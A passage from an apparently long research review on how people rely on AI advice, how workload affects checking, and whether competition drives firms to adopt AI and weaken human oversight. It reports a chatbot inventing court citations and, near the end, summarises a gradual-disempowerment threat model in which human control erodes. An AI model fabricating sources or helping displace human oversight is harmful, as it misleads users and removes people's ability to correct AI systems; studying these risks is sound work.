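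The size of the effects at the two extremes calls for some caution, because people with very low or very high scores in one month tend to score closer to the average in the next, whatever happens to them. Agents without the assistant who started from similar scores should show how large this drift is. But the average rating of the lowest-rated agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, almost the whole estimated effect of 0.81. This implies that the ratings of similar agents without it hardly changed, which would be surprising in a group defined by its low scores. Some of the estimated gain may therefore be ordinary drift. This doubt applies much less to the difference in how often the two groups used the assistant.

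### What people bring to the AI

In customer support, the customer chooses the problem, but Otis and colleagues let users choose which problems to bring to the AI. Their trial, which Imas summarises, covered 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A random group of them could message an AI business mentor, built on GPT-4, on WhatsApp. On average the mentor made no difference, but owners who had been doing well increased their revenue by more than 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

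According to Imas, the mentor did not give the two groups different advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder and more open-ended problems, where advice was more difficult to act on. For example, an owner can use advice on wording a special offer the same day, but may lack the money to follow sensible suggestions for saving a failing shop. This explanation is plausible, but the owners chose their own questions, and a struggling business may have harder problems whatever its owner asks. Either way, the trial gives reason not to assume that weak performers who turn to AI will gain from it as the support agents did.

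People do seem to want help when they find a task hard. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain over coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that proposed moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own move, and one with a delegate that made the move without the player being able to veto it. Players could also act without the AI on any turn.

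Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser for future games, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none. People who wanted AI help rated the games as about 25% more mentally demanding than those who wanted none. People who found the games demanding also earned slightly less.

This supports the idea that weaker performers delegate more, but not strongly, because players rated their effort after the games, and dealing with the AI may itself have been tiring. Each turn lasted only 60 seconds, and the AI took about 10 seconds to answer. Players' confidence ratings do not fit the idea. Before the games, the people who went on to refuse AI help had the lowest confidence in their own play, at 3.63 out of 5, compared with 4.00 to 4.25 in the other groups. Trust in AI did predict use, but only modestly.

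Most people who wanted help also wanted to make the final decision themselves. Groups earned the most when they had the AI delegate, but their advantage over groups without AI was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured participants' ability before anyone had access to AI. The 132 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked alone in the first and last rounds. In the second round, some could ask an AI to reveal the positions of either one or three objects, for a small points penalty.

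With the AI that revealed three positions, weaker performers handed over more of the work. People whose first-round scores were below the median asked for help sooner and on more of the puzzles (37%, compared with 22% for those above the median). Only 43 people had this version.

The AI was always right, so asking often did not lead anyone into error, but it may have hurt weaker performers later. In the last round, the weaker half placed 2.63 objects correctly per minute and the stronger half 5.19, compared with 3.36 and 4.82 among people who had never had AI. Wu and colleagues link the wider gap to the early and frequent requests for help, although the experiment did not vary how often people asked. The support agents, by contrast, seem to have learned from the suggestions they followed, possibly because a complete reply shows how to handle a customer, while knowing where one object goes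 is little help with the next puzzle.

### Knowing one's own ability

With the three-position AI, the weaker puzzle-solvers were also more confident than the stronger ones that they had found a strategy. Misplaced confidence like this can determine whether AI helps. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2025), in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to judge from photographs how likely each of 160 people was to be over 21. For some photographs, some participants also saw an AI's confidence score. They knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

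The AI improved performance more for people who were worse at the task. Among people of equal ability, the gains were larger for those who judged their own ability more accurately.

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and two people are each right 60% of the time. The first knows this, follows the AI, and reaches 75%. The second thinks she is right 85% of the time, so she keeps her own answers and stays at 60%. A third person is right 85% of the time but thinks she is right only 60% of the time. If she follows the AI, she drops to 75%. Both the second and third people misjudge their own accuracy, but the second delegates too little and the third too much.

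Caplin and colleagues then simulated what would happen if everyone judged their own ability correctly. AI would have narrowed the performance gap between participants by nearly twice as much as it did in the experiment. If AI cut a gap of 10 points to 7 in the experiment, for example, accurate self-assessment would bring it down to a little over 4. Much of the equalising effect of AI therefore depends on weak performers recognising that they are weak. The simulation does not show how to help them do this. Unlike most office workers, participants also knew how accurate the AI was compared with other people.

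People who know their average accuracy may still hand over the wrong cases. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl, Gupta and Ketter (2022) had people and an AI classify images. The two together did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which images to pass to a person, but not when the person chose which images to pass to the AI. Although people tried to delegate sensibly, they did so poorly because they could not tell which images they were likely to get wrong, not because they disliked the AI.

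Suppose a person would classify 70 of 100 images correctly and an AI would get 80 right, and the AI is also 80% accurate on the images she finds hard. If she delegates exactly the 30 she would have got wrong, the AI gets 24 of them right and the total is 94. If she picks 30 at random, her rate of delegation is the same but the total is 73, which is worse than the 80 she would get by delegating all 100.

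Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who understood AI less were more open to using it, apparently because it struck them as magical. They did not think AI more capable or more ethical than better-informed people did. The finding seems to conflict with the accounts of Danish workers who said that a lack of training kept them from using ChatGPT, but being open to AI is different from using it at work. Knowing little about AI also does not mean that someone is bad at their job.

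### Do weak performers lead?

Weak performers would be a special risk if they both delegated more and checked less. The Alibaba experiment allows a rough test of whether they check less, because the researchers could compare the assistant's diagnosis with the problem the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-rated agents used a suggestion in 40.4% of chats where the two matched and in 37.0% of chats where they did not. For the highest-rated agents, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%.

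The researchers conclude that the best agents were no better than the weakest at spotting a bad suggestion, because both groups used the assistant about 4 points less when its diagnosis did not match. Relative to how much they used the assistant, though, the best agents cut back by about a fifth and the weakest by less than a tenth. Both groups still used most of the mismatched suggestions they would have used if the diagnosis had matched. The test also misses some errors, because an agent who accepts a wrong diagnosis may record it as the customer's problem, and the chat then counts as a match. Huang and colleagues' model treats skill at a job and skill at checking AI as separate, and these figures are no reason to combine them.

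Weaker performers do not, in general, adopt AI more than others. In Denmark, inexperienced workers adopted it more, but so did higher earners, and the employer's attitude mattered more than either experience or earnings. There is better evidence that weaker performers delegate more when everyone has the tool and a set task, as at Alibaba and in the puzzle experiment. At the software firm, weaker agents did not rely on AI more, at least by the firm's own measure, and the best agents increasingly followed advice that did not help them.

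Even at Alibaba, most of the use came from agents outside the lowest-rated fifth. If agents in every fifth worked the same number of days, the lowest-rated fifth accounted for about 27% of use and the highest-rated fifth for about 13%. A manager who watched only the lowest-rated fifth would miss the delegation that harmed customers most.

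## Whether overload and time pressure increase delegation

According to the checking rule, a busy person should check less, unless the loss from an error grows with the value of her time. Several experiments have tested this by varying the workload or the deadline.

### A queue of customers

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) created a small service job in the laboratory. Simulated customers arrived at random, each wanting a joke. Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes, then chose one of eight others to recommend. In some versions, they could instead select an algorithm's choice with a single click. According to a University of Michigan news release, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, about 400 people took part.

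The experiment varied the load and the quality of the algorithm. Under high load, a customer arrived every 8 seconds on average, or about 37 customers in each of the five 5-minute rounds. Participants earned more when customers liked the jokes and when they got them sooner, counting time in line. With three people waiting, an extra second of thought delays those three and the customer being served, so a long line raises w, the value of the participant's time.

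Participants were more willing to follow the algorithm when the load was high and when the algorithm was better. They served customers faster than people who had no algorithm only when the load was high and the algorithm was good, although working faster would have raised their earnings in every version. Many apparently took the advice but still spent time deciding whether to take it. The better algorithm improved participants' recommendations, but those given the worse one made slightly worse recommendations than people working alone.

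Load may increase reliance on an algorithm partly through learning. In an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), the effect grew over time because busy participants had more chances to use the algorithm and see the results. Participants saw the payoff from each customer immediately after serving them, so someone who served 30 customers in a round saw far more evidence than someone who served 10. Comparing people after the same number of customers, rather than minutes, would help separate the effect of haste from that of learning. Teaching participants about the algorithm's benefits also made them rely on it more.

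### Many decisions in one sitting

Managers who screen proposals face a different kind of load, one that builds up over a session. *When Do Decision-Makers Rely on AI?* (2024) theorizes that a heavier workload makes them rely on the AI more, while repeated disagreement with it makes them rely on it less. A manager near the end of a long list may accept the AI's view because she is tired, or ignore it because she has disagreed with it so often.

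The researchers tested the theory on innovation proposals, with 53 young business professionals in a laboratory and 88 managers in one firm, and interviewed 20 people. Their conference abstract gives the predictions but no results, so it does not show which force is stronger.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports a related field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 quick decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw its written reasons. People followed the AI more when they saw its reasons than when they saw only its recommendation. Someone without time to test the reasons may simply be persuaded by them, even though they should make the recommendation easier to check. The experiment doesn't show that haste caused this, because everyone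 was screening quickly.

### Deadlines in the laboratory

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested time pressure on 28 trained pathology experts. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

If I is the expert's first estimate, A the AI's and F the final one, reliance on the AI is

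|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

Reliance is 0 for an expert who ignores the AI and 1 for one who adopts its estimate. Time pressure raised reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. For an expert who first said 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60%, that would raise the final answer from 49.6% to 50.8%.

In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, experts dropped a correct judgement for a wrong one from the AI in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Relying on the AI still improved performance overall and reduced the decline that time pressure caused when experts worked alone. The study had 28 participants and one kind of task, so it could easily have missed a modest change in the 7% figure. Rosbach and colleagues also note that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure, while others found less.

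A larger experiment had mixed results. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. People do this barely better than chance. Participants made a first judgement, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time, though they did not tell participants so. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three pay rules:

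- **Baseline:** 50 cents for each correct answer.
- **Threat of loss:** the same bonus, minus 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- **Time limit:** the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

With the time limit, participants took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 at baseline, which was faster than they had to go. Their accuracy fell slightly. One participant wrote that in the timed cases "I ended up relying on the AI's decision".

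The averages only partly support that account. If time pressure simply made people follow an AI more, they would switch to its answer more often whether it was right or wrong. Among participants who saw an explanation of the advice, the time limit made them less likely to accept correct advice and more likely to accept wrong advice. They became worse at telling good advice from bad, which isn't the same as delegating more. Among those who saw no explanation, the time limit had little effect on their use of correct advice but made them somewhat more likely to accept wrong advice. In the statistical models, pressure predicted accuracy but neither measure of reliance.

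Unlike a deadline, money at stake raises the loss from an error, which should lead to more checking. Under the threat of loss, Haduong and Smith's participants took 40% longer over their own judgement and 10% longer over the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose also took longer, and they followed wrong advice slightly more, though that difference was not statistically significant. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. Higher stakes can therefore make people slower and more cautious, but the extra time doesn't give them the skill to spot an error if they lack it.

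### Radiologists and a rising number of scans

Laboratory sessions are short, so they reveal little about people who work with an AI for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers about 117,000 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Between August 2019 and July 2022, eight sites in one American hospital system introduced an AI that flags scans likely to show a clot.

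Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second. Over the same period, the average number of these scans per radiologist per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. From these figures, it looks as if overloaded doctors were accepting the AI's findings with little scrutiny.

But the averages of 5.3 and 10.4 compare the periods before and after the AI arrived, while the fall in rejections happened entirely after it arrived. The system's monthly scan total matches the period of that fall more closely. It had reached about 900 by 2020, dropped early that year as COVID-19 spread, and then rose to between 1,200 and 1,600 from late 2020. The workload may therefore have grown between the first and second years, so the timing does not rule it out as a cause of the fall in rejections.

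Comparisons within the AI period give it little support:

| Comparison | Share of AI flags rejected |
|---|---|
| Day shift | 18.5% |
| Evening shift | 16.3% |
| Night shift | 15.4% |
| Weekdays | 16.1% |
| Weekends | 17.0% |
| Quarters of radiologists, by number of these scans read | 14.7% to 16.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In the comparison by number of scans, the median ranged from 7 scans in the lowest quarter to 982 in the highest.

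But these are poor measures of how busy someone is. Ten such scans a month is one every three days, and a radiologist's workload depends mostly on everything else she reads. A night shift can be quiet or frantic. The time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours, but that includes the time a scan spends waiting, so we can't tell from it whether anyone read faster. A proper test would compare the same radiologist's decisions on days with long and short worklists.

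Learning could also explain the fall in rejections, since radiologists may have found out from later scans and patients' progress that the flags were usually right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that learning and growing deference would look alike in their data. Two details suggest that the radiologists kept examining scans themselves. Alerts almost always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so the AI usually gave a second opinion. Radiologists also continued to diagnose clots in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had cleared, although this share fell sharply for the typical radiologist.

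Steadily growing overload does not explain the rejection rates of the most sceptical radiologists. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% in the first year to 30% in the second, then rose to about 50% by the fifth.

The software and the readers changed too. The developer built the alerts more closely into the worklist and the image viewer, which may have made the AI's findings easier to see. The average radiologist appears in the data for only 1.7 years, so many who read scans in the second year may not have been there in the first. The researchers chart the spread of rejection rates in each year without tracking individuals. If the doctors who left were unusually sceptical, the average rejection rate would have fallen even if no individual doctor's views had changed.

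Learning and turnover are therefore at least as plausible explanations as overload. For now, the study is weak evidence that workload makes radiologists defer to AI, and that claim rests mainly on pairing the 12% figure with the doubled volume.

### Supervising an AI while serving customers

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 service workers in a trial at Alibaba over 17 days in August 2024. A randomly chosen 302 supervised an AI agent that handled certain standard problems by itself, while also handling all other chats. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. A monitoring algorithm called in the supervisor when the AI was stuck or the customer was growing annoyed, and supervisors could also step in earlier.

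The standard chats became about a sixth shorter, but their customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.09 points in the chats supervisors handled themselves. The average rating across all chats did not clearly change, because only about 6% of chats involved standard problems.

The researchers sorted the AI's chats by how they ended and matched each one to a similar chat handled by a worker without the AI.

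| What happened | Share of AI chats | Effect on rating | Effect on repeat contacts within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm called the worker because the AI was stuck | 44.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Algorithm called the worker because the customer was upset | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −0.86 | no clear change |

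When the algorithm transferred an upset customer to a worker, it did so late in the chat, and the worker put in less effort. These workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over from the AI, compared with about 10 in other takeovers, and did less to find out what was wrong or offer a solution. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, explains in the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer.

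Multiplying each effect on ratings by its share of chats gives a total loss of about 0.45 points, close to the measured 0.41. About two-thirds of this loss comes from chats in which nobody stepped in, and less than a fifth comes from chats in which a person stepped in late to help an upset customer. Customers whose chats the AI finished alone were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so they may have disliked how it talked to them more than what it did.

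Selection effects probably make late interventions by workers look less effective than they are. The researchers could match chats on the customer's history and the type of problem, but not on how short-tempered the customer was that day. Some customers who got upset with the AI would have got upset with a person too. Workers may also have stepped in early where they saw an easy way to help, which would make early intervention look more effective than it is.

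The trial doesn't show the effect of overload either, because supervisors had about as many simultaneous chats as the other workers. It does show where people put their attention when they have to divide it. Supervisors switched away from their own chats less often and spent about 6 seconds less away from each one. They had a financial reason to do this, because they were paid for both the quality and the number of their own chats, but only for the number of AI-eligible chats. They might therefore have neglected the AI's chats even when they weren't busy.

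Supervising AI can also overload workers, which then weakens their supervision. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* describes a survey of workers' experiences with AI by researchers working with the consultancy BCG. Workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload than those with little, according to the technology news site ITPro. These are workers' own ratings, and employers may assign AI oversight to people whose jobs are already demanding. Still, a firm that counts only the hours its AI saves will overestimate how much time its staff have left for checking.

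### Late reviewers and lawyers short of resources

Deadlines are also associated with more chatbot use outside the laboratory. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that chatbots had written or heavily changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

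Late reviewers may have used a chatbot because they ran out of time or because they cared little about reviewing. The share was also higher among reviewers who were less likely to answer the authors' replies, and among those who reported less confidence in their reviews. An indifferent reviewer may start late, use a chatbot and ignore the replies, and might have used one even with a month to spare. A conference could separate the two explanations by giving randomly chosen reviewers an extra week.

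In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, told the court that his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, which made the citations harder to check. But he also said he had not believed ChatGPT could make up cases, so he would have had no reason to check them even with plenty of time.

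One case can't show which lawyers are most at risk, and even a list of every known case would be biased. Courts discover an invented citation when an opponent or a judge looks it up, so such lists leave out lawyers who caught the error in time and those whose citations nobody checked. The reasons lawyers give also need some caution, because a lawyer facing a penalty may prefer pleading ignorance or pressure of work to admitting that checking didn't seem worth the trouble.

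### When busy people ignore the AI

Overload can also make people follow a computer's advice less. Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings and reminders, and doctors dismiss many of them, a habit known as *alert fatigue*. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied it among primary care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017). With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. The researchers found no effect of workload itself, so the number and repetition of alerts seem to have mattered more than the number of patients. These systems used fixed rules, not modern AI, but an AI that interrupts people makes the same demand on their attention.

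A machine can also give busy people more to think about. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, model a person who decides how much attention each case deserves. Let μ be the probability, before she thinks about the case, that the right answer is yes, and let λ be the cost of attention relative to the value of a right answer. A busy person has a high λ. In the solution that Boyacı and colleagues derive, she says yes with probability

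μ / (1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − μ) / (e^(1/λ) − 1),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. It does so only when μ is between 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)) and e^(1/λ)/(1 + e^(1/λ)). Outside that range, she goes with her first impression and gives the case no thought.

Suppose a doctor's patients each have a 15% chance of a disease. If she has plenty of time (λ = 0.25), the range runs from about 2% to 98%, so she thinks about every patient. If she is very busy (λ = 1), the range runs from about 27% to 73%. Since 15% falls below it, she assumes that everyone is healthy.

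Now suppose a machine can rule out the disease in 62.5% of patients, which leaves a 40% chance in the rest. The doctor with plenty of time can skip the patients it has cleared. She thinks harder about the others, but by the model's measure her total attention falls by about a third. The busy doctor, who used to think about none of her patients, now has to think about more than a third of them. Boyacı and colleagues use this reasoning to conclude that machine input can increase effort when people are most short of time or attention.

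The busy doctor in this example makes better decisions with the machine than without it. In the model, however, reading the machine's output takes no time or effort. If the output took time to open and understand, she might never look at it, and would then go on assuming that everyone is healthy.

Whether overload makes people follow an AI more or less therefore depends on whether following it is quicker than what they would otherwise do. Let h be the minutes it takes to follow the AI's advice, m the minutes it takes to carry on without it, and G the benefit to the person of following it. She follows the advice when

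G > w(h − m).

A higher value of time, w, makes her more likely to follow if following is quicker (h < m) and less likely if it is slower (h > m).

In the joke experiment, participants could click once on the algorithm's choice instead of comparing eight jokes, so busy participants followed it more. A doctor who gets a warning about a prescription has already made her decision, and she can dismiss the warning with a click, while heeding it means going back over the case. At Alibaba, the AI continued the chat unless the supervisor stepped in, so following it took no time and a busy supervisor would tend to leave it alone.

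A hurried person can therefore rely too much on one system and too little on another during the same shift. A doctor with a full waiting room may dismiss a correct drug warning and, a minute later, sign an AI-written visit summary that leaves out the patient's allergy.

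## Whether competition pushes firms to adopt AI

A shop manager who learns that most rival shops use chatbots has two reasons to install one. She may fear losing customers to shops that answer faster or charge less, and she may conclude that chatbots must work, since so many similar shops have paid for them. Only the first reason is competitive pressure, because the second would be just as sound if the other shops were in a distant city and shared none of her customers.

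A manager's reason for adopting a chatbot affects how much control people keep over it. A manager who has learned that chatbots work can install one at her own pace and keep checking its answers, while one who fears being undercut may feel that she has to skip the checks.

### A model of rivals' choices

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, put both reasons into one model. Each firm chooses k, the amount it invests in AI, and makes a profit of

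Ak − ½k².

A is the return on each unit of investment, and ½k² is the cost of adjusting to the technology, which grows faster than the investment itself. Profit is highest when k equals A, so a firm invests more when it expects a higher return. For a firm in country 1, this gives

k = (1 − λ)E[ω₁] + λ(1 − χ)E[K₁] + λχE[K₂].

E[...] is the firm's best estimate of the quantity in brackets. ω₁ is how productive AI is in the firm's own country, and K₁ and K₂ are the average investment of firms in that country and abroad. λ, which is at least 0 and below 1, measures how much the return depends on what other firms invest. χ, between 0 and ½, is the share of that dependence that comes from firms abroad.

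Suppose λ is 0.5 and χ is 0.2. If a firm hears news that leads it to expect the average domestic firm to invest 10 units more, its competitive response is to invest 4 units more itself. If the news is about foreign firms instead, the response is only 1 unit. If the news also convinces the firm that AI is 6 units more productive than it had thought, the firm invests another 3 units because of this learning.

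The model predicts that firms respond more to news about domestic firms than to news about foreign ones, provided that χ is low enough. But a stronger response to domestic news can't show which of the two reasons explains it, because domestic firms are both closer rivals and a better guide to how AI will perform locally.

The model also assumes that λ is never negative, so other firms' investment in AI never makes it less attractive to a given firm. In practice it could, because if every rival shop switches to chatbots, a shop with human agents may win the customers who dislike chatbots. So experiments are needed to show whether firms follow their rivals.

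### The experiment in twelve countries

Baumann and colleagues ran their experiment within a regular survey of firms by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. The experiment ran from 19 November to 15 December 2025, according to its trial registry entry, *Innovation Across Borders*. A senior executive answered for each firm, and 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries answered all the key questions.

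The executives first estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Interviewers then told a random half of them the actual shares, taken from an earlier round of the survey. Finally, all the executives predicted what similar firms would do over the next twelve months and said how much of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

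Most managers had underestimated how many of their rivals were investing in AI. On average, their guesses were 14 percentage points too low for domestic firms and 7 points too low for foreign firms. The true domestic share ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria, while the average guess ranged only from about 12% to 22%. Fear of falling behind depends on what managers believe about their rivals, so it was probably weaker than the true figures would suggest.

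| Average answer | Uninformed firms | Informed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic firms expected to invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Firms in Germany, France and Italy expected to invest in AI | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| Own investment planned for AI | 8.33% | 10.13% |

Since the informed firms received both figures at once, these averages do not separate the effects of domestic and foreign news. To separate them, the researchers relied on differences in the firms' mistakes. An executive whose estimate was far too low for her own country but right for the other three learned something new only about domestic firms. Comparing her plans with those of an uninformed executive who had made the same mistakes shows the effect of the domestic news.

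Each one-point rise in the share of domestic firms that executives expected to invest raised their own firm's planned AI share by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no statistically significant effect. This makes it less likely that executives were just giving the answer they thought the interviewer wanted, because in that case the foreign figure should have moved them too.

However, the foreign effect may not be exactly zero. If each one-point rise in domestic expectations raises planned investment by 0.57 points, the 4.3-point rise should have raised it by about 2.5 points, but it rose by only 1.8. The researchers estimated the effect of foreign beliefs at −0.22, which would explain most of the difference. The 0.57 may also be too high for the average firm, since the method gives more weight to firms that had made large mistakes.

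The news seems to have had more effect on how much firms planned to invest in AI than on whether they planned to invest at all. About 78% of uninformed firms already expected to put some money into AI. The estimated effect on whether firms planned to invest was positive but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

### Fear or learning?

Baumann and colleagues compared markets to separate the effect of fearing rivals from the effect of learning from other firms. A monopolist can learn from firms elsewhere but has no rival to fall behind, so competitive pressure should be strongest where many firms share a market. The researchers measured concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares. In less concentrated markets, a one-point rise in expected domestic investment raised a firm's own planned share by 0.80 points, compared with 0.42 in more concentrated ones. The effect was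 also larger for firms with low sales (0.84 against 0.43) and for firms that exported little (0.71 against 0.49).

This pattern is only weak evidence that competition plays a role. In each comparison, the news shifted beliefs too weakly in the group with the larger estimated effect to give a reliable estimate. Small firms may also have more to learn from others, because they are less likely to have specialists who can judge AI.

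The survey also defined "similar firms" very broadly. It divided each country's firms into four sectors (construction, industry, trade and services) and two size classes, so a small hotel and a small accountancy firm would have received the same figure, though neither is likely to take the other's customers. The message called these firms "potential competitors", and some executives may have believed this, but much of what they heard was about firms that were not their rivals.

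### Italy and Germany

An earlier experiment in Italy had a different result. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) studied about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey in early 2025. They told a random half what share of similar-sized firms in their sector used AI or robots, or planned to by the end of 2024. This raised the share of competitors that firms expected to use these technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%.

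The share of firms planning to use robots rose from 37.6% to 44.3%, but plans to use AI did not change significantly. The estimated effect was 2.1 points for predictive AI, such as sales forecasting, and −0.2 points for generative AI. However, the 90% confidence intervals include increases of up to 7.4 and 5.1 points, so the effect on AI could have been about as large as the effect on robots.

Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms felt less urgency about AI than about robots because most firms using AI were still experimenting with it, while those with robots tended to use them extensively. About half of the uninformed firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. The message may also have mattered because it combined AI and robots in one figure, so a factory manager could easily have taken it as news about robots.

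The two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. The Italian experiment tested whether firms would use AI at all, and the twelve-country experiment found no significant effect on that either. The twelve-country experiment did find a clear effect on how much firms would invest, but the Italian researchers did not measure investment in the same way.

In Italy, the news had a somewhat larger effect on robot plans in more concentrated markets, whereas competitive pressure should produce a larger effect in less concentrated ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but firms in concentrated markets clearly responded, so learning probably played some part.

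Both experiments measured plans, which firms may not carry out. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, also checked what German firms had done a year later. Under the registered design, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), one group of firms would receive research on AI's productivity gains, another the rate of AI use in their industry, and a third neither. Both kinds of information made firms more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. AI adoption was more likely a year later in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

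News about competitors also had some direct effects. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, which looks like a response to competition. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business. This fits learning from competitors better than fear of being left behind, which should have made them more pessimistic.

| | Twelve EU countries | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
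| Time of experiment | Late 2025 | Early 2025 | June 2024 |
| News given | Share of similar firms investing in AI | Share of similar firms using AI or robots | AI use in the industry, or AI's productivity gains |
| Outcome | Planned share of investment | Planned use by 2027 | Use a year later |
| Main result | Higher planned AI investment | More planned use of robots, no clear change for AI | More AI use where the respondent had authority |

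The three experiments support the view that firms respond to each other when they adopt AI, but none measured whether firms let AI make decisions. A firm that raises AI from 8% to 10% of its investment might buy a chatbot that settles complaints on its own, or software that helps staff catch a chatbot's mistakes.

### When human checks become a disadvantage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could remove human control even if most people want to keep it and no AI system seizes power.

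The argument starts from the idea that the economy serves people largely because firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. As AI becomes better and faster than people at decisions such as where to invest and which suppliers to use, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that do not. Firms can also copy an AI system cheaply, run it day and night, and avoid many of the taxes and rules that apply to human staff. Once firms expect to automate a job, they have less reason to train people for it, which makes automation harder to avoid.

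If wages fell as a share of income, people would have less influence as customers. They would also have less influence over governments, which would no longer depend on them for taxes and labour. Firms that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to oppose new rules. People could end up with little control over the economy even if each firm's choices made sense for that firm.

*Adopt or Be Undercut* (Ziekenoppasser-Powell, 2026) limits its argument to public bodies and companies listed on the stock market. It argues that directors have a duty to run a company efficiently, and that once the company's peers have cut their costs with AI, it is judged against those lower costs. It also argues that firms that don't adopt AI eventually leave the market.

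Both are theoretical arguments. In the twelve-country survey, 30% of firms used no AI at the end of 2025 and only 9% used it significantly, so a firm could evidently stay in business without it. Firms with little or no AI use most often said that they saw no use for it or lacked the skills. But Kulveit and colleagues describe AI that makes most business decisions better than people do, and a 2025 survey can't show what would happen then.

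The complaint example shows when checking would put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. Checking 100 replies at 8 minutes each takes 800 minutes and prevents 8 wrong answers, so dropping the checks saves money only if each wrong answer costs the shop less than 100 minutes of staff time. If an error costs more than that, a rival that drops the checks raises its own costs and can't use the change to undercut other firms.

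In the earlier example, an error took up 600 minutes of people's time in total, so competition would remove a worthwhile check whenever the shop bore less than a sixth of that harm. It could do so even when the shop bore more, because the savings come at once and the losses later. A careful shop might go out of business before its rival suffered the losses from its own mistakes.

Competitive pressure also depends on how much money AI saves. If staff cost €30 an hour and spend eight minutes checking each complaint, and one order in 50 leads to a complaint, checking costs €4 per complaint but only 8 cents per order. Few shops would lose many customers by charging 8 cents more. The pressure should be much stronger in fields such as law and medicine, where skilled people's time makes up a large part of the price.

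Competition can also weaken control without anyone deciding to stop checking. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) describes an AI assistant for doctors. A doctor could use the time it saves to listen to patients for longer, or managers could give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. In the second case, competitive pressure on the practice overloads the remaining doctor.

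### Customers, courts and regulators

If customers value human judgement, firms could profit from keeping it. Customers may notice when it is missing, since those in the Alibaba trial gave lower ratings to chats in which a supervised AI agent was used. But low ratings do not show that customers would pay more for human judgement or shop elsewhere to get it. Customers also can't easily see whether the person who approves a refund has read the case. Kulveit and colleagues add that customers can protect human roles only while they have money to spend, and in the scenario the researchers describe, customers are running out of money.

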